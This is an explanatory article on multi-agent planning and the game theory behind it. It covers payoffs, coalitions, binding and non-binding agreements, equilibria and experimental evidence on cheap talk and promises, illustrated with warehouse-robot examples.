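# Collaboration, competition, coalitions and commitment in multi-agent planning

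## The planning problem and the three modelling choices

Multi-agent planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions in advance for several agents whose actions affect one another. The agents may be robots in a warehouse, companies in a supply chain or programs that act for people. *Introduction to Planning in Multiagent Systems* (de Weerdt and Clement, 2009) defines it loosely as planning "by and for a group of agents". The field takes its idea of a plan from single-agent planning and most of its ideas about conflict from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

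A planning problem for one agent consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a set of goals. A *state* is a list of the facts that hold at one moment. An *action* has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it adds and deletes. In the notation of Torreño, Onaindia and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning*, taking action $\alpha$ in state $S$ produces the state $S' = (S \setminus del(\alpha)) \cup add(\alpha)$. For example, lifting a crate requires the robot to stand beside it, deletes "the crate is on the floor" and adds "the robot holds the crate". Actions can also have *costs*. *Goals* are the facts that should hold at the end, sometimes with a reward attached to each. A *plan* is an ordered set of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goals hold. These definitions make it clear what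 counts as an answer to "find the lowest-cost plan that reaches the goal", although a computer may need a very long time to find one.

Planning with several agents means finding a *joint plan*, which consists of one plan for each agent. The agents execute their plans together, and the combined effect decides the outcome. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) defines a joint plan for a group $J$ as a function $\Pi$ that gives each member a sequence of $k$ actions. For any smaller group $J'$ inside $J$, the plan splits into that group's part, $\Pi^{J'}$, and the part of the remaining members, $\Pi^{-J'}$. Most of the definitions below hold one part fixed and vary the other.

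Reaching the goal is no longer enough to determine which joint plan to choose. Bowling, Jensen and Veloso (2002), in *A Formalization of Equilibria for Multiagent Planning*, illustrate this with a toy soccer field of four squares. Agent A has the ball and must carry it west into the goal, agent B stands in the way, and A fails if it bumps into B. The field, the rules and A's goal stay the same in four cases, but A's plan depends on how B behaves. If B moves at random, A should wait until B is out of the way and then go in, which eventually works, but with no limit on how long it takes. If B is a teammate, A can hold still while B steps south, then go straight in. If B is an opponent, A can only move north and south at random and try to get past, with no guarantee of scoring. If B wants A to score, but only through the southern square, A should step south and then west, because the teammate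 plan would leave both agents standing still forever.

Costs raise the same difficulty even when no agent is hostile. Torreño and colleagues describe a delivery that one transport agency could complete alone, but that costs least overall if a second agency's truck takes the package for the last stretch. They can assume the second agency will send its truck because they define cooperative planning as the work of agents that are not self-interested and share one goal. Without that assumption, an agent may refuse to carry out its part of the cheapest plan.

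A modeller needs a *solution concept*, the rule that determines which joint plans count as answers. Choosing one requires first settling three things: whose payoffs count; whether groups may act together and, if so, what outsiders do; and what the agents can say to each other, when they can say it, and how binding it is.

### Whose payoffs count

Two robots, A and B, work in a warehouse. They can carry a heavy crate together, which earns each of them 4 after costs, or do small jobs alone, which earns each of them 3. If one robot turns up at the crate and the other goes off to work alone, the robot left holding the crate gets 0 and the one that leaves gets 5, because it has the small jobs to itself. A's payoff comes first in each cell:

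| | B carries | B works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A carries** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A works alone** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each row and column of the table stands for a whole plan. Jordán and Onaindia (2015), in *Game-Theoretic Approach for Non-Cooperative Planning*, build such tables from the agents' plans. They note that the number of possible plans grows exponentially even when the plans stay fairly short, so they restrict their method to agents with a few alternative plans each.

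Suppose first that both robots belong to one owner who cares only about the total. This is a *common-payoff problem*, in which all agents receive the same reward, so $u_1(\pi) = u_2(\pi) = \dots = u_n(\pi)$ for every joint plan $\pi$. The four cells are now worth 8, 5, 5 and 6, and the best joint plan is to carry the crate.

Even with a shared payoff, the robots may not reach the best outcome. When both work alone, the total is 6, and if only one switches to carrying, the total falls to 5. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call this kind of failure miscoordination in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. In an experiment, they trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars yield to an emergency vehicle by moving right, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Both models had the same aim, yet together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations,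 compared with 2 of 40 for untrained versions.

Now give the robots separate owners, so that each cares only about its own number. Whatever B does, A earns more by working alone: 5 instead of 4 if B carries, 3 instead of 0 if B does not. The same holds for B. The only *Nash equilibrium*, a joint plan from which no single agent gains by changing its own part, is for both to work alone. Writing $\pi_{-i}$ for the plans of everyone except agent $i$, the condition is

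$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi_i'.$$

Both robots would prefer the 4 they would each earn if both carried. Moving from "both alone" to "both carry" is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off: $u_i(\pi') \ge u_i(\pi)$ for all $i$, with strict inequality for at least one. This table is a prisoner's dilemma, which is a *mixed-motive problem* because the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Hammond and colleagues use the word "conflict" for any outcome of such a problem where a Pareto improvement is still possible, which includes two robots doing small jobs in separate aisles.

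In the last case B is hostile, and its payoff is simply A's loss. That makes a *zero-sum problem*, $u_A(\pi) + u_B(\pi) = 0$, and A's sensible choice is its *maximin plan*, the plan whose worst possible result is best:

$$\max_{\pi_A} \min_{\pi_B} u_A(\pi_A, \pi_B).$$

Carrying could leave A with 0, while working alone earns at least 3, so A works alone. Randomising does not help here. A *pure strategy* is one definite plan, and a *mixed strategy* $\sigma_i$ gives each plan a probability. Agents that randomise independently have the expected payoff

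$$u_i(\sigma) = \sum_{\pi} \sigma_1(\pi_1)\cdots\sigma_n(\pi_n)\, u_i(\pi).$$

If A carries with probability $p$, it can guarantee itself an average of only $3 - 3p$, which is highest at $p = 0$. But in rock-paper-scissors, every pure strategy loses to some reply, and only choosing each move with equal probability protects a player from losing on average.

Maximin is attractive because it doesn't require a model of the opponent. Hammond and colleagues note that in two-player zero-sum problems, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its payoff whatever the opponent does, so a designer can build a strong player without knowing whom it will face. Mixed-motive problems offer no such guarantee and are far more common. There are 144 distinct two-player games in which each player has two options and ranks the four outcomes, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) reports that the players have some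 common interest in the overwhelming majority of them. Research does not reflect these proportions. By the same report's rough keyword count, machine learning and reinforcement learning papers directed around 10 to 15% of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

### Groups and outsiders

A joint plan is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing course alone. If agents can also change course together, the condition is harder to meet, and sometimes no plan meets it. In the crate problem, neither robot gains by changing alone from "both alone", but both gain if they switch to carrying together. No other cell is better for both robots than "both carry", but each robot gains by leaving on its own. In the two remaining cells, the robot stuck with the crate prefers to walk away. The crate problem therefore has no solution if the modeller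 lets both individuals and pairs deviate and gives them no way to bind themselves.

With a third agent, planning also has to account for coalitions. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, pure conflict is rare among more than two players, because a third will typically give some pair a chance to cooperate, if only against the third. A *coalition* is a group that chooses its plans together, and the agents outside it are its *outsiders*. What a coalition can achieve depends on what the outsiders do. Suppose a third robot, C, is in the corridor through which A and B must take the crate, and a blocked crate earns nothing. If C keeps to a plan that leaves the corridor free, the pair can earn 8. If C acts to minimise their earnings, they can count on only 6, from their small jobs. If C follows its own interests, the result depends on what C wants, and perhaps on whether A and B can pay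 it to move. Calculating the core, game theory's test of whether a division of gains gives any coalition a reason to break away, also requires an assumption about what outsiders will do.

### What agents can say, and whether it binds

Agents may communicate only before they act, or also while they act and observe. De Weerdt and Clement note that agents that cannot communicate during execution may have to do all their coordinating beforehand. When agents have the same preferences, communicating beforehand is usually enough. One agent announces what it will do and the others plan around that, since none has a reason to lie.

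Self-interested robots with the payoffs in the table above gain nothing from talking. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) suggests two tests for a statement such as "I will carry". It is *self-committing* if the speaker wants to do what it said once the listener believes it. It is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Here the statement fails the first test because a robot that has persuaded its partner to carry does better by leaving. It fails the second because the robot wants its partner to carry whatever it intends to do itself.

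A binding joint plan changes this. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) study a three-stage procedure. Each agent proposes an action for itself, then sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them, and finally acts. If every agent commits, the system carries out the proposals. Otherwise, each agent chooses its own action. Suppose both robots propose carrying. If both commit, each gets 4; if either declines, they return to the original problem and a payoff of 3. B can't gain by proposing to work alone, because A would see the proposal and decline. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma under these rules. It is not the only one, because if A is going to decline anyway, B's decision to commit makes no difference.

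Binding agreements matter most when an agent must do its share of the work after it no longer has a reason to. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* gives an example in which two agents have incompatible goals, each worth 10 to its owner. They toss a coin and then work together on the winner's goal, which reduces each agent's utility by 2. The winner ends with 8 and the loser with −2, so each agent's expected utility before the toss is 3. If the winner instead worked alone, it would be only 1. But after the toss, the loser would prefer not to do its share.

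Now lower the payoff for leaving a partner at the crate from 5 to 3:

| | B carries | B works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **A carries** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A works alone** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game now has two pure-strategy equilibria, "both carry" and "both alone", and a mixed one in which each robot carries with probability 3/4 and expects to earn 3. Carrying is worthwhile for a robot that thinks its partner is more than 75% likely to carry too. Neither robot is tempted to cheat any more, so the only remaining obstacle is doubt about the partner, which talk can plausibly remove. "I will carry" is now self-committing, and a robot that secretly plans to work alone gains nothing by lying, because it earns 3 whatever its partner believes.

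It is less clear how much talk helps when the payoff for leaving is, say, 3.5. Both equilibria survive, but a robot that means to work alone now gains if its partner goes to the crate, so it has a reason to promise falsely. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that promises in this position carry no information. Farrell and Rabin saw the force of the argument but suspected that talk would still help a good deal. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this experimentally and found that players who chose their message before their action coordinated well. That supports Farrell and Rabin's view as a prediction about people, but it is weaker evidence about software, which may not take words at face value as people tend to. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, observes that adding a round of talk to the model does not by itself make coordination the only prediction,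 because everyone ignoring what everyone says is also an equilibrium.

### Three meanings of "commitment"

The literature uses one word for three different things, and an argument about one of them often fails for the others.

In much of game theory and law, a commitment is an *enforced agreement*. Something outside the parties' later choices, such as a court, a deposit or a piece of software, prevents or penalises breaking it. The penalty need not be large. If a robot is fined 2 for leaving its partner at the crate, its payoff falls from 5 to 3, which is the change from the first table to the second. A fine of that size makes a promise to carry credible, but it does not force the robots to carry, since "both alone" remains an equilibrium.

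In research on teamwork, a commitment is more often an intention that an agent keeps until it has a reason to drop it, for instance because the crate has arrived or the lift has broken down. No one enforces the commitment, but it stops a team member from reconsidering at every step, so the others can plan around it. Munindar Singh, in *Commitments for MAS*, calls this psychological commitment and distinguishes it from social commitment, which one agent owes to another. Singh recalls that AI researchers at first resisted the social kind. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* still explicitly warns against confusing the two. Social commitments are not automatically enforceable either. Enforcement plays little part in *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments*, in which Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) study agents with aligned objectives. One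 agent gives up some reward so that another can earn more, and the problem is to find the commitment with the highest joint reward.

The remaining sense is a *first mover's irrevocable choice*, such as an invading general's decision to burn the boats. It needs no agreement, and its value depends entirely on how others respond. Suppose robot A bolts itself to the crate where B can see it. If B would get 5 for leaving, it leaves and A gets 0. If B would get only 3 for leaving, it joins in and both get 4. Similarly, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* points out that an unconditional promise to cooperate does not solve the prisoner's dilemma, but a promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does would.

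### How planning researchers sort their problems

De Weerdt and Clement arrange multi-agent planning problems along three axes of their own. The first runs from independent agents, which share no resources, to strongly related ones, such as agents lifting a box together. The second runs from cooperative agents, such as RoboCup robots, to self-interested ones, such as companies in a supply chain. The third runs from no communication to reliable communication, with rescue robots in a disaster area near the first end and companies near the second.

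The degree of dependence is mostly a fact about the task, and it determines how much the modeller's choices matter. If the robots never need the same crate or corridor, each can plan alone. The other two axes only partly cover whose payoffs count and what agents can say. Self-interest is the far end of its scale, so there is no place for an agent that actively wants another to fail, or for a coalition facing outsiders. The axes also do not record whether agents must keep their promises, even when a reliable channel delivers them. Even the definition of a solution leaves open the main question of which agents' goals must be achieved, since it requires only "a set of achieved goals for some of the agents".

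These gaps reflect the methods available at the time. De Weerdt and Clement wrote that most techniques could handle agents that cooperated, communicated reliably and depended on each other only weakly. They found work connecting game theory to multi-agent planning "surprisingly scarce", although game theorists had debated coalitions and binding agreements for more than sixty years.

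## From 1928: game theory separates binding from non-binding agreements

Game theory's first general result concerned players who have no use for an agreement. The mathematician Émile Borel had posed the problem, as *Von Neumann, Ville, and the Minimax Theorem* recounts, and John von Neumann solved it in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928), "On the Theory of Parlour Games". His minimax theorem covers zero-sum problems with two players. Suppose robot A wants to get through one of two corridors and a hostile robot B can block only one of them. A earns 3 by getting through the northern corridor, 1 by getting through the southern one and 0 if B is in the way:

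| | B blocks north | B blocks south |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes north** | 0 | 3 |
| **A goes south** | 1 | 0 |

If B can find out A's plan, A gets 0. If A can find out B's plan, B does best to block north, and A takes the southern corridor for 1. Randomising closes the gap between 0 and 1. If A goes north with probability 1/4, it earns 3/4 on average whichever corridor B blocks. If B blocks north with probability 3/4, A earns 3/4 on average whichever way it goes. Von Neumann proved that the two figures always meet when both sides can use mixed strategies:

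$$\max_{\sigma_A}\min_{\sigma_B} u_A(\sigma_A,\sigma_B)=\min_{\sigma_B}\max_{\sigma_A} u_A(\sigma_A,\sigma_B).$$

The common figure is the *value* of the game. A could publish its probabilities without losing anything, as long as it kept each day's draw secret. The robots have nothing to agree on, because any joint plan that gives A more than 3/4 gives B less than B can secure alone. If there are several equilibria, they don't need to coordinate on one. As the mathematician John Nash noted in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), any good strategy for one side of a two-player zero-sum game forms an equilibrium with any good strategy for the other. This isn't true in the crate problem where leaving a partner gives a payoff of 3. If one robot plays its part of "both carry" and the other plays its part of "both alone", one of them gets 0.

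### Three robots and one crate

Von Neumann did not publish on games again for sixteen years, according to *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*. His next work was *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), written with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and much of it dealt with games of three or more players. Suppose some of the players form a coalition $S$. In a zero-sum game, the other players together lose exactly what $S$ gains. If they also form a coalition, the game has only two sides, and the 1928 theorem gives $S$ a value, $v(S)$. The function $v$, which assigns such a value to every coalition, is the game's *characteristic function*.

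This reduces a complicated game to a short list of numbers, but it assumes that members of a coalition can bind themselves to act as one. It also assumes that payoffs are *transferable*, meaning that the members can divide $v(S)$ among themselves however they like, for example with money.

Most planning problems are not zero-sum, so the modeller has to decide what the outsiders do. For now, let them keep out of the way. Add a third robot, C, to the warehouse, where there is one crate and carrying it takes two robots. A robot working alone earns 3, any pair earns 8, and all three earn 11, because two carry the crate while the other does small jobs. Let $x_A$, $x_B$ and $x_C$ be their shares of the 11. No pair has a reason to break away if

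$$x_A+x_B\ge 8,\qquad x_A+x_C\ge 8,\qquad x_B+x_C\ge 8.$$

Each share appears twice in these conditions, so adding the conditions gives $2(x_A+x_B+x_C)\ge 24$. The robots would need a total of at least 12, but they have 11. Game theorists later used the term *core* for the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by acting alone, and in this example the core is empty.

Some robot can always make a better offer. Suppose A and B carry the crate and take 4 each, leaving C with 3. C can offer A 4.5 to change partners and keep 3.5 for itself. B, now left with 3, can offer C an equal split of the 8 that a pair earns. A can then win C back with 4.25. An equal division of the 11 is also unstable, because two robots with 3⅔ each have 7⅓ between them and could earn 8 as a pair. Binding agreements don't solve this problem, because they hold a pair together only after it signs, and until then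 every robot can wait for a better offer.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own solution was a *stable set* of divisions. No coalition can move from one division in the set to another in the set that all its members prefer. From any division outside the set, some coalition can move to one in the set that all its members prefer. In the crate problem, the divisions (4, 4, 3), (4, 3, 4) and (3, 4, 4) form a stable set. Any other division leaves at least two robots with less than 4, and those two can split 8 equally. The answer is plausible, but it doesn't determine which robot gets only 3.

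A small change in the numbers can also make the core non-empty. With a total of 12, the only stable division gives each robot 4. With a total of 11, a charge of 2/3 on any pair that breaks away is enough to make equal shares stable, because the pair would then net 7⅓, the same amount its members already have together.

### Nash's umpire

Nash classified games by whether something outside the game enforces agreements. In a *cooperative* game, players can communicate and form coalitions "which will be enforced by an umpire". In a *non-cooperative* game, each player acts independently, without communication or collaboration. These labels describe the rules rather than the players' attitudes, so two robots that want to help each other but cannot make binding agreements are in a non-cooperative game. Nash's definitions also tie communication to enforcement, which leaves out agents that can communicate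 but have no umpire. Much of the later work on agreements concerns those agents.

For non-cooperative games, Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has an equilibrium, if the players can randomise. The proof starts from any combination of mixed strategies $\sigma$ and adjusts it. For each agent $i$, it raises the probability of every pure strategy $\alpha$ that would earn more than the agent earns now:

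$$\varphi_{i\alpha}=\max\bigl(0,\;u_i(\alpha,\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\bigr),\qquad \sigma_i'(\alpha)=\frac{\sigma_i(\alpha)+\varphi_{i\alpha}}{1+\sum_\beta \varphi_{i\beta}}.$$

The adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one combination unchanged. Every agent uses at least one pure strategy that earns no more than the agent's current average. If the agent had a better strategy, the adjustment would lower that pure strategy's probability. No probability changes at the fixed point, so no agent has a better strategy, and the combination is an equilibrium. An equilibrium can still be a poor outcome, as it is for the robots stuck at "both alone".

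Nash also treated games with an umpire. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) derives a solution for two players in two ways, from axioms about what any settlement should look like and from a model of the negotiation itself. The *Nash bargaining solution* starts from the payoffs $d_1$ and $d_2$ that the players get if they fail to agree and maximises the product of their gains:

$$\max_{u}\;(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2),\qquad u_1\ge d_1,\;u_2\ge d_2.$$

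If two robots can divide a payoff of 8 and each would earn 3 without a deal, they get 4 each. If A could earn 4 without a deal and B only 2, A would get 5 and B 3. A robot with a better fallback therefore gets a larger share, even if it never uses the fallback.

The product matters more when the robots cannot transfer payoffs. Suppose each still earns 3 without a deal, and their only joint plans pay (9, 4) and (5, 6). Either plan gives a product of 6, but tossing a fair coin between them gives expected payoffs of (7, 5) and a product of 4 × 2 = 8, the highest available. Always choosing (9, 4) would give a higher total, 13 instead of 12, but the robots reject it because A cannot transfer any of its extra income to B. Nash thought it unnecessarily restrictive to assume that payoffs can be transferred, or even compared, between players. He argued that the modeller can include any possible side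 payments among the moves.

Nash wanted to treat negotiation as part of a larger non-cooperative game, in which offers and demands are moves and the modeller looks for equilibria. For example, suppose two robots each demand a share of a total payoff of 8. If the demands fit, each robot gets what it asked for, and otherwise each gets 3. Demands of 4 and 4 are an equilibrium, but so are 5 and 3. Demands of 6 and 6 are also an equilibrium, because a robot would have to lower its demand to 2 or less to reach a deal, and it gets 3 without one. The modeller therefore needs a further argument to single out equal shares. A robot that could make an irrevocable demand before the other would ask for almost 5, leaving the other just over 3. Heinrich von Stackelberg found this kind of advantage for market leaders, and Thomas Schelling later studied it as commitment.

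Von Neumann and Morgenstern publicly criticised Nash's theories on several occasions, according to a seminar transcript published by the Nobel Prize organisation (2017). However, the core is used to study who will join whom when agreements are enforced, while Nash equilibrium is used to study what each agent would do without enforcement. A joint plan can be a Nash equilibrium even when a group of agents would prefer to abandon it together.

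### Agreements without an umpire

Robert Aumann's *strong equilibrium* (1959) extended Nash's test to groups. A joint plan $\pi$ is a strong equilibrium if no coalition $S$ has an alternative $\pi_S'$ such that

$$u_i(\pi_S',\pi_{-S})>u_i(\pi)\quad\text{for every } i\in S.$$

In the crate problem where leaving a partner yields 3, "both alone" is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one, because the pair can switch to carrying and raise both payoffs from 3 to 4. "Both carry" is a strong equilibrium. When leaving yields 5, no strong equilibrium exists, because under every joint plan either the pair or a single robot can gain by deviating.

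It seems odd to reject "both alone" because of an agreement to carry that would collapse at once. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) therefore counts only self-enforcing deviations. A single agent's deviation always counts. A pair's deviation counts only if neither member would gain by abandoning it, and a larger group's counts only if no smaller group inside it has a further profitable deviation that itself counts. When the payoff for leaving is 5, "both alone" is *coalition-proof*, because an agent would gain by leaving the agreement to carry. When the payoff is 3, the agreement would last, so "both alone" is not coalition-proof.

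Even this weaker test can leave a game without a solution. *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) describes a game in which three players each show heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 lose a penny each and player 3 wins two. In one Nash equilibrium, everyone tosses their own coin, and players 1 and 2 lose half a penny each on average. If those two both showed heads instead, their average would rise to zero, but player 3 would then want to show tails. In each of the other two equilibria, players 1 and 2 also have a joint deviation that neither would abandon.

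Players 1 and 2 can solve this by tossing a single coin and both showing the side it lands on. They then always match each other, player 3 cannot predict them, and everyone's average payoff is zero. No individual or group can gain by deviating. This is a *correlated plan* because both players' choices depend on the same coin, and they could not reproduce it by randomising independently.

Aumann introduced the general idea in 1974. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a signal draws a joint plan at random, each agent learns only its own part, and no agent gains by disobeying if the others obey. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, illustrates it with the game of chicken. Here two robots meet in a narrow corridor:

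| | B yields | B pushes on |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A pushes on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each pure equilibrium favours one robot. In the mixed equilibrium, each robot yields with probability 2/3 and earns 4⅔ on average. Suppose instead that a traffic controller picks one of the three collision-free cells with equal probability and privately tells each robot what to do. If A is told to push on, it knows that B will yield, so A earns 7 by obeying and would earn 6 by yielding. If A is told to yield, B is equally likely to yield or push on, so A earns 4 on average by obeying and would earn 3.5 by pushing on. Both robots therefore obey, and each earns 5 on average. The instructions must be private because a robot that knew both had been told to yield would push on.

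A correlated equilibrium is also easier to compute. If $p(\pi)$ is the probability of drawing the joint plan $\pi$, the conditions are

$$\sum_{\pi_{-i}}p(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})\bigl[u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})-u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})\bigr]\ge 0$$

for every agent $i$, every recommended plan $\pi_i$ and every alternative $\pi_i'$. They are linear in the probabilities, so standard linear programming can find the best equilibrium in a game that is small enough to write out as a table. The conditions for a mixed Nash equilibrium multiply the agents' probabilities together, which makes them harder to solve.

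A shared signal does not replace enforcement. In Aumann's example of a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. Choosing the lone defector by coin toss would give each player an average of 3, but whoever lost the toss would also defect. The players would need an umpire to enforce the result, because a mediator could only give advice.

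Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, describe a case between binding and non-binding agreements, the *coarse correlated equilibrium*. Each player decides whether to commit to the signal before learning what it recommends, and a player who commits cannot withdraw afterwards. In their example, each player gets 3 in the only correlated equilibrium. With a signal that both players accept in advance, each gets 4, and a player who opts out while the other stays in gets at most 2⅔.

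### What outsiders do when a group breaks away

In a strong, coalition-proof or correlated equilibrium, outsiders are assumed to keep to their plans when a group or an individual considers deviating. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's characteristic function instead assumes that outsiders minimize the coalition's payoff. This is reasonable in a zero-sum game, where the outsiders gain whatever the coalition loses. In other games, retaliating may also hurt the outsiders.

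Whether the three robots have a stable division depends on how the excluded robot responds when a pair breaks away. If it keeps out of the way, any pair can earn 8, and the core is empty. If it can block the corridor, as in the earlier example, the pair can count on only 6 from small jobs, so any two robots must receive at least 6 between them, instead of 8. The core then contains many divisions, including equal shares, which give every pair 7⅓, and unequal ones such as (5, 3, 3).

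The threat to retaliate may not be believable, because a robot that spends the day blocking a corridor gives up the 3 it could earn from small jobs. If it has not bound itself to block, the pair may reasonably expect it to go back to work, and the core is empty again. A modeller who assumes the worst will therefore sometimes call an agreement stable when only an empty threat protects it. Assuming that outsiders never react leads to the opposite mistake, calling a stable agreement unstable, if they are hostile or profit from changing their plans.

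A coalition's guaranteed payoff also depends on how much hostile outsiders know about its plan. In the corridor problem at the start of this section, A can guarantee 0 if it must commit to one route first, but 1 if it can choose after seeing which corridor B blocks. Mixed strategies remove this difference for a single agent. A coalition also needs a source of randomness that its members share, and from 1997 onwards researchers studied what a team can guarantee without one.

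### When talk should help, and when it does

If nothing enforces an agreement, players can rely only on talk. A statement that is both self-committing and self-signaling should be credible, but Farrell and Rabin point out that two such statements can conflict. If two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different places, each may announce a favourite. Both announcements are credible but incompatible, though either would have settled where to meet if only one person had spoken.

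Talk can help a little even when interests conflict. Moreno and Wooders consider two firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for one. Both lose 2 if both enter; a lone entrant gains 1 while the other firm loses 1; and both get 0 if neither enters. Without talk, the symmetric equilibrium is for each firm to enter with probability 1/2, and each loses 1/2 on average. With talk, each firm can first announce "enter" with probability 3/4. If the announcements differ, both firms follow them; otherwise, each enters with probability 1/2. This reduces the average loss to 5/16 without requiring either firm to trust the other.

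Aumann's 1990 objection to self-serving promises may depend on whether people choose their action or their message first. Farrell found the objection compelling if they choose the action first, but thought the situation much less clear if they choose the message first.

In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) tested the objection on 160 volunteers in Manchester, who played ten rounds with a new partner each time. Both players chose between a safe and a risky option, and in half the sessions they announced their intentions first. If both took the risk, each earned 1,000 points, but a player who took it alone earned nothing. In one game the safe option always earned 800, so nobody had a reason to mislead. In the other it earned 700 if the partner also played safe and 900 if the partner took the risk, so every player had a reason to promise falsely to take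 the risk.

Players made almost the same announcements in both games, but the results differed. When nobody had a reason to mislead, pairs in which both players had announced the risky option both chose it 137 times out of 148. When players had a reason to mislead, such pairs both chose it only 32 times out of 130. These results seem to clearly support Aumann.

Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, an earlier version of the study described above, found nearly the opposite. The experiment used 162 participants in Barcelona and let only one player in each pair send a written message. When senders wrote the message before choosing their action, receivers took the risk after 94% of promises to do so, and senders kept 94% of those promises. When senders had to choose their action first, the probability of the risky choice after such a promise fell to 52%, in line with Farrell's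 distinction. The table gives the share of all pairs that reached the better equilibrium in games with a reason to mislead, alongside Clark and colleagues' game without one:

| Experiment | Reason to mislead | Messages | Both took the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | no | none | 2% |
| Clark and colleagues | no | both players | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | yes | none | 5.5% |
| Clark and colleagues | yes | both players | 18.5% |
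| Charness | yes | none | 19% |
| Charness | yes | one player, before acting | 86% |

The risk itself does not explain the difference. In both Clark and colleagues' game with a reason to mislead and one of Charness's three versions, the risky option is worth taking only if the partner is at least 7/8 likely to take it too, yet pairs in Charness's version coordinated after 77 of 89 promises. In an earlier experiment by Cooper and colleagues, where players had no reason to mislead, one-way messages produced the better result in only 53% of cases, compared with 90% for two-way messages, although one-way messages may be less confusing. The gain from deceiving a partner was also larger, relative to the best payoff, in Manchester than in Barcelona. Aumann identified a real weakness in such promises, but the experiments do not support the conclusion that they carry no information.

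Honest talk does not guarantee the best equilibrium either. Clark and colleagues ran a further game in which players had an incentive to tell the truth, and the safe equilibrium paid 900 while the risky one paid 1,000. Fewer than half of the announcements were for the risky option, and players mostly used talk to settle on the safe one.

Talk should matter least in the prisoner's dilemma, since a selfish player defects whatever anyone says. Charness's one-way written messages had little effect there. Senders promised cooperation 80% of the time, but 90% of all choices were defections. Communication did more in a larger body of experiments on *social dilemmas*, in which each person gains by defecting although everyone would be better off cooperating. Sally published a meta-analysis, *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, in 1995. Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social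 Dilemmas* (2010) later pooled 45 effect sizes and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average. If cooperation scores follow a bell curve, the average person who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of those who could not.

Face-to-face discussion had an effect of 1.21, compared with 0.46 for written messages, which may help explain why Charness's brief notes did so little. The effect was stronger in larger groups. Whether people talked before or during play made no statistically significant difference in repeated dilemmas.

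One explanation is that the payoffs in the table are not the ones people care about. Farrell and Rabin suggested that many people want to cooperate if others do, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. If leaving a partner at the crate caused 2 units' worth of guilt, the payoff of 5 would fall to 3, just as it would with a fine, and talking could then help the partners coordinate. In *Covenants without Swords*, Bicchieri (2002) compares two explanations for these motives. Discussion may make people feel like members of one group, or it may activate social norms such as keeping promises, which is the explanation Bicchieri favours.

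Direct tests of promises give that view some support. *Promises on the go (2023)* reports two cafeteria experiments with 406 German students in total. In one of them, 63% kept a promise to pay back at least half of €4, although breaking it had no foreseeable negative consequences. In a control group that simply chose whether to return money, 22% paid. Urban (2025) reports in *Why a Simple Promise Makes People More Honest* that voluntary, unenforceable promises significantly reduced lying in three experiments with 7,200 people in Norway and the United States.

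It is hard to tell whether promising makes people more trustworthy or whether trustworthy people are more willing to promise. In the trust game of *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, people who promised behaved better than those who did not, even when the message never reached the other player. But average trustworthiness did not fall when the experimenters allowed only messages without promises, which suggests that the promises had revealed who was trustworthy without making anyone more so.

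Goeschl and Soldà (2024), in *(Un)Trustworthy pledges and cooperation in social dilemmas*, describe the earlier evidence on whether pledges increase cooperation as inconclusive. Koch and Lange (2026), in *Making and breaking promises*, modelled an experiment on the Paris climate agreement, in which parties announce contributions and review one another's announcements. The review led people to pledge more, but not necessarily to contribute more.

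## From 1985: planning agents negotiate instead of being assumed helpful

The first researchers to plan for several computers at once worked with agents whose goals did not conflict, so they did not need game theory's distinction between binding and non-binding agreements. In Reid Smith's Contract Net, from the late 1970s, one computer announces a task, others bid for it and the best bidder gets the contract. Victor Lesser and Daniel Corkill studied which data and hypotheses processors should share when they work on a common problem. Michael Georgeff showed how to merge separately made plans so that agents did not interfere with each other when using a shared resource. These systems rely on agents to report honestly and do what others ask, which their designers could count on because they had written all the programs.

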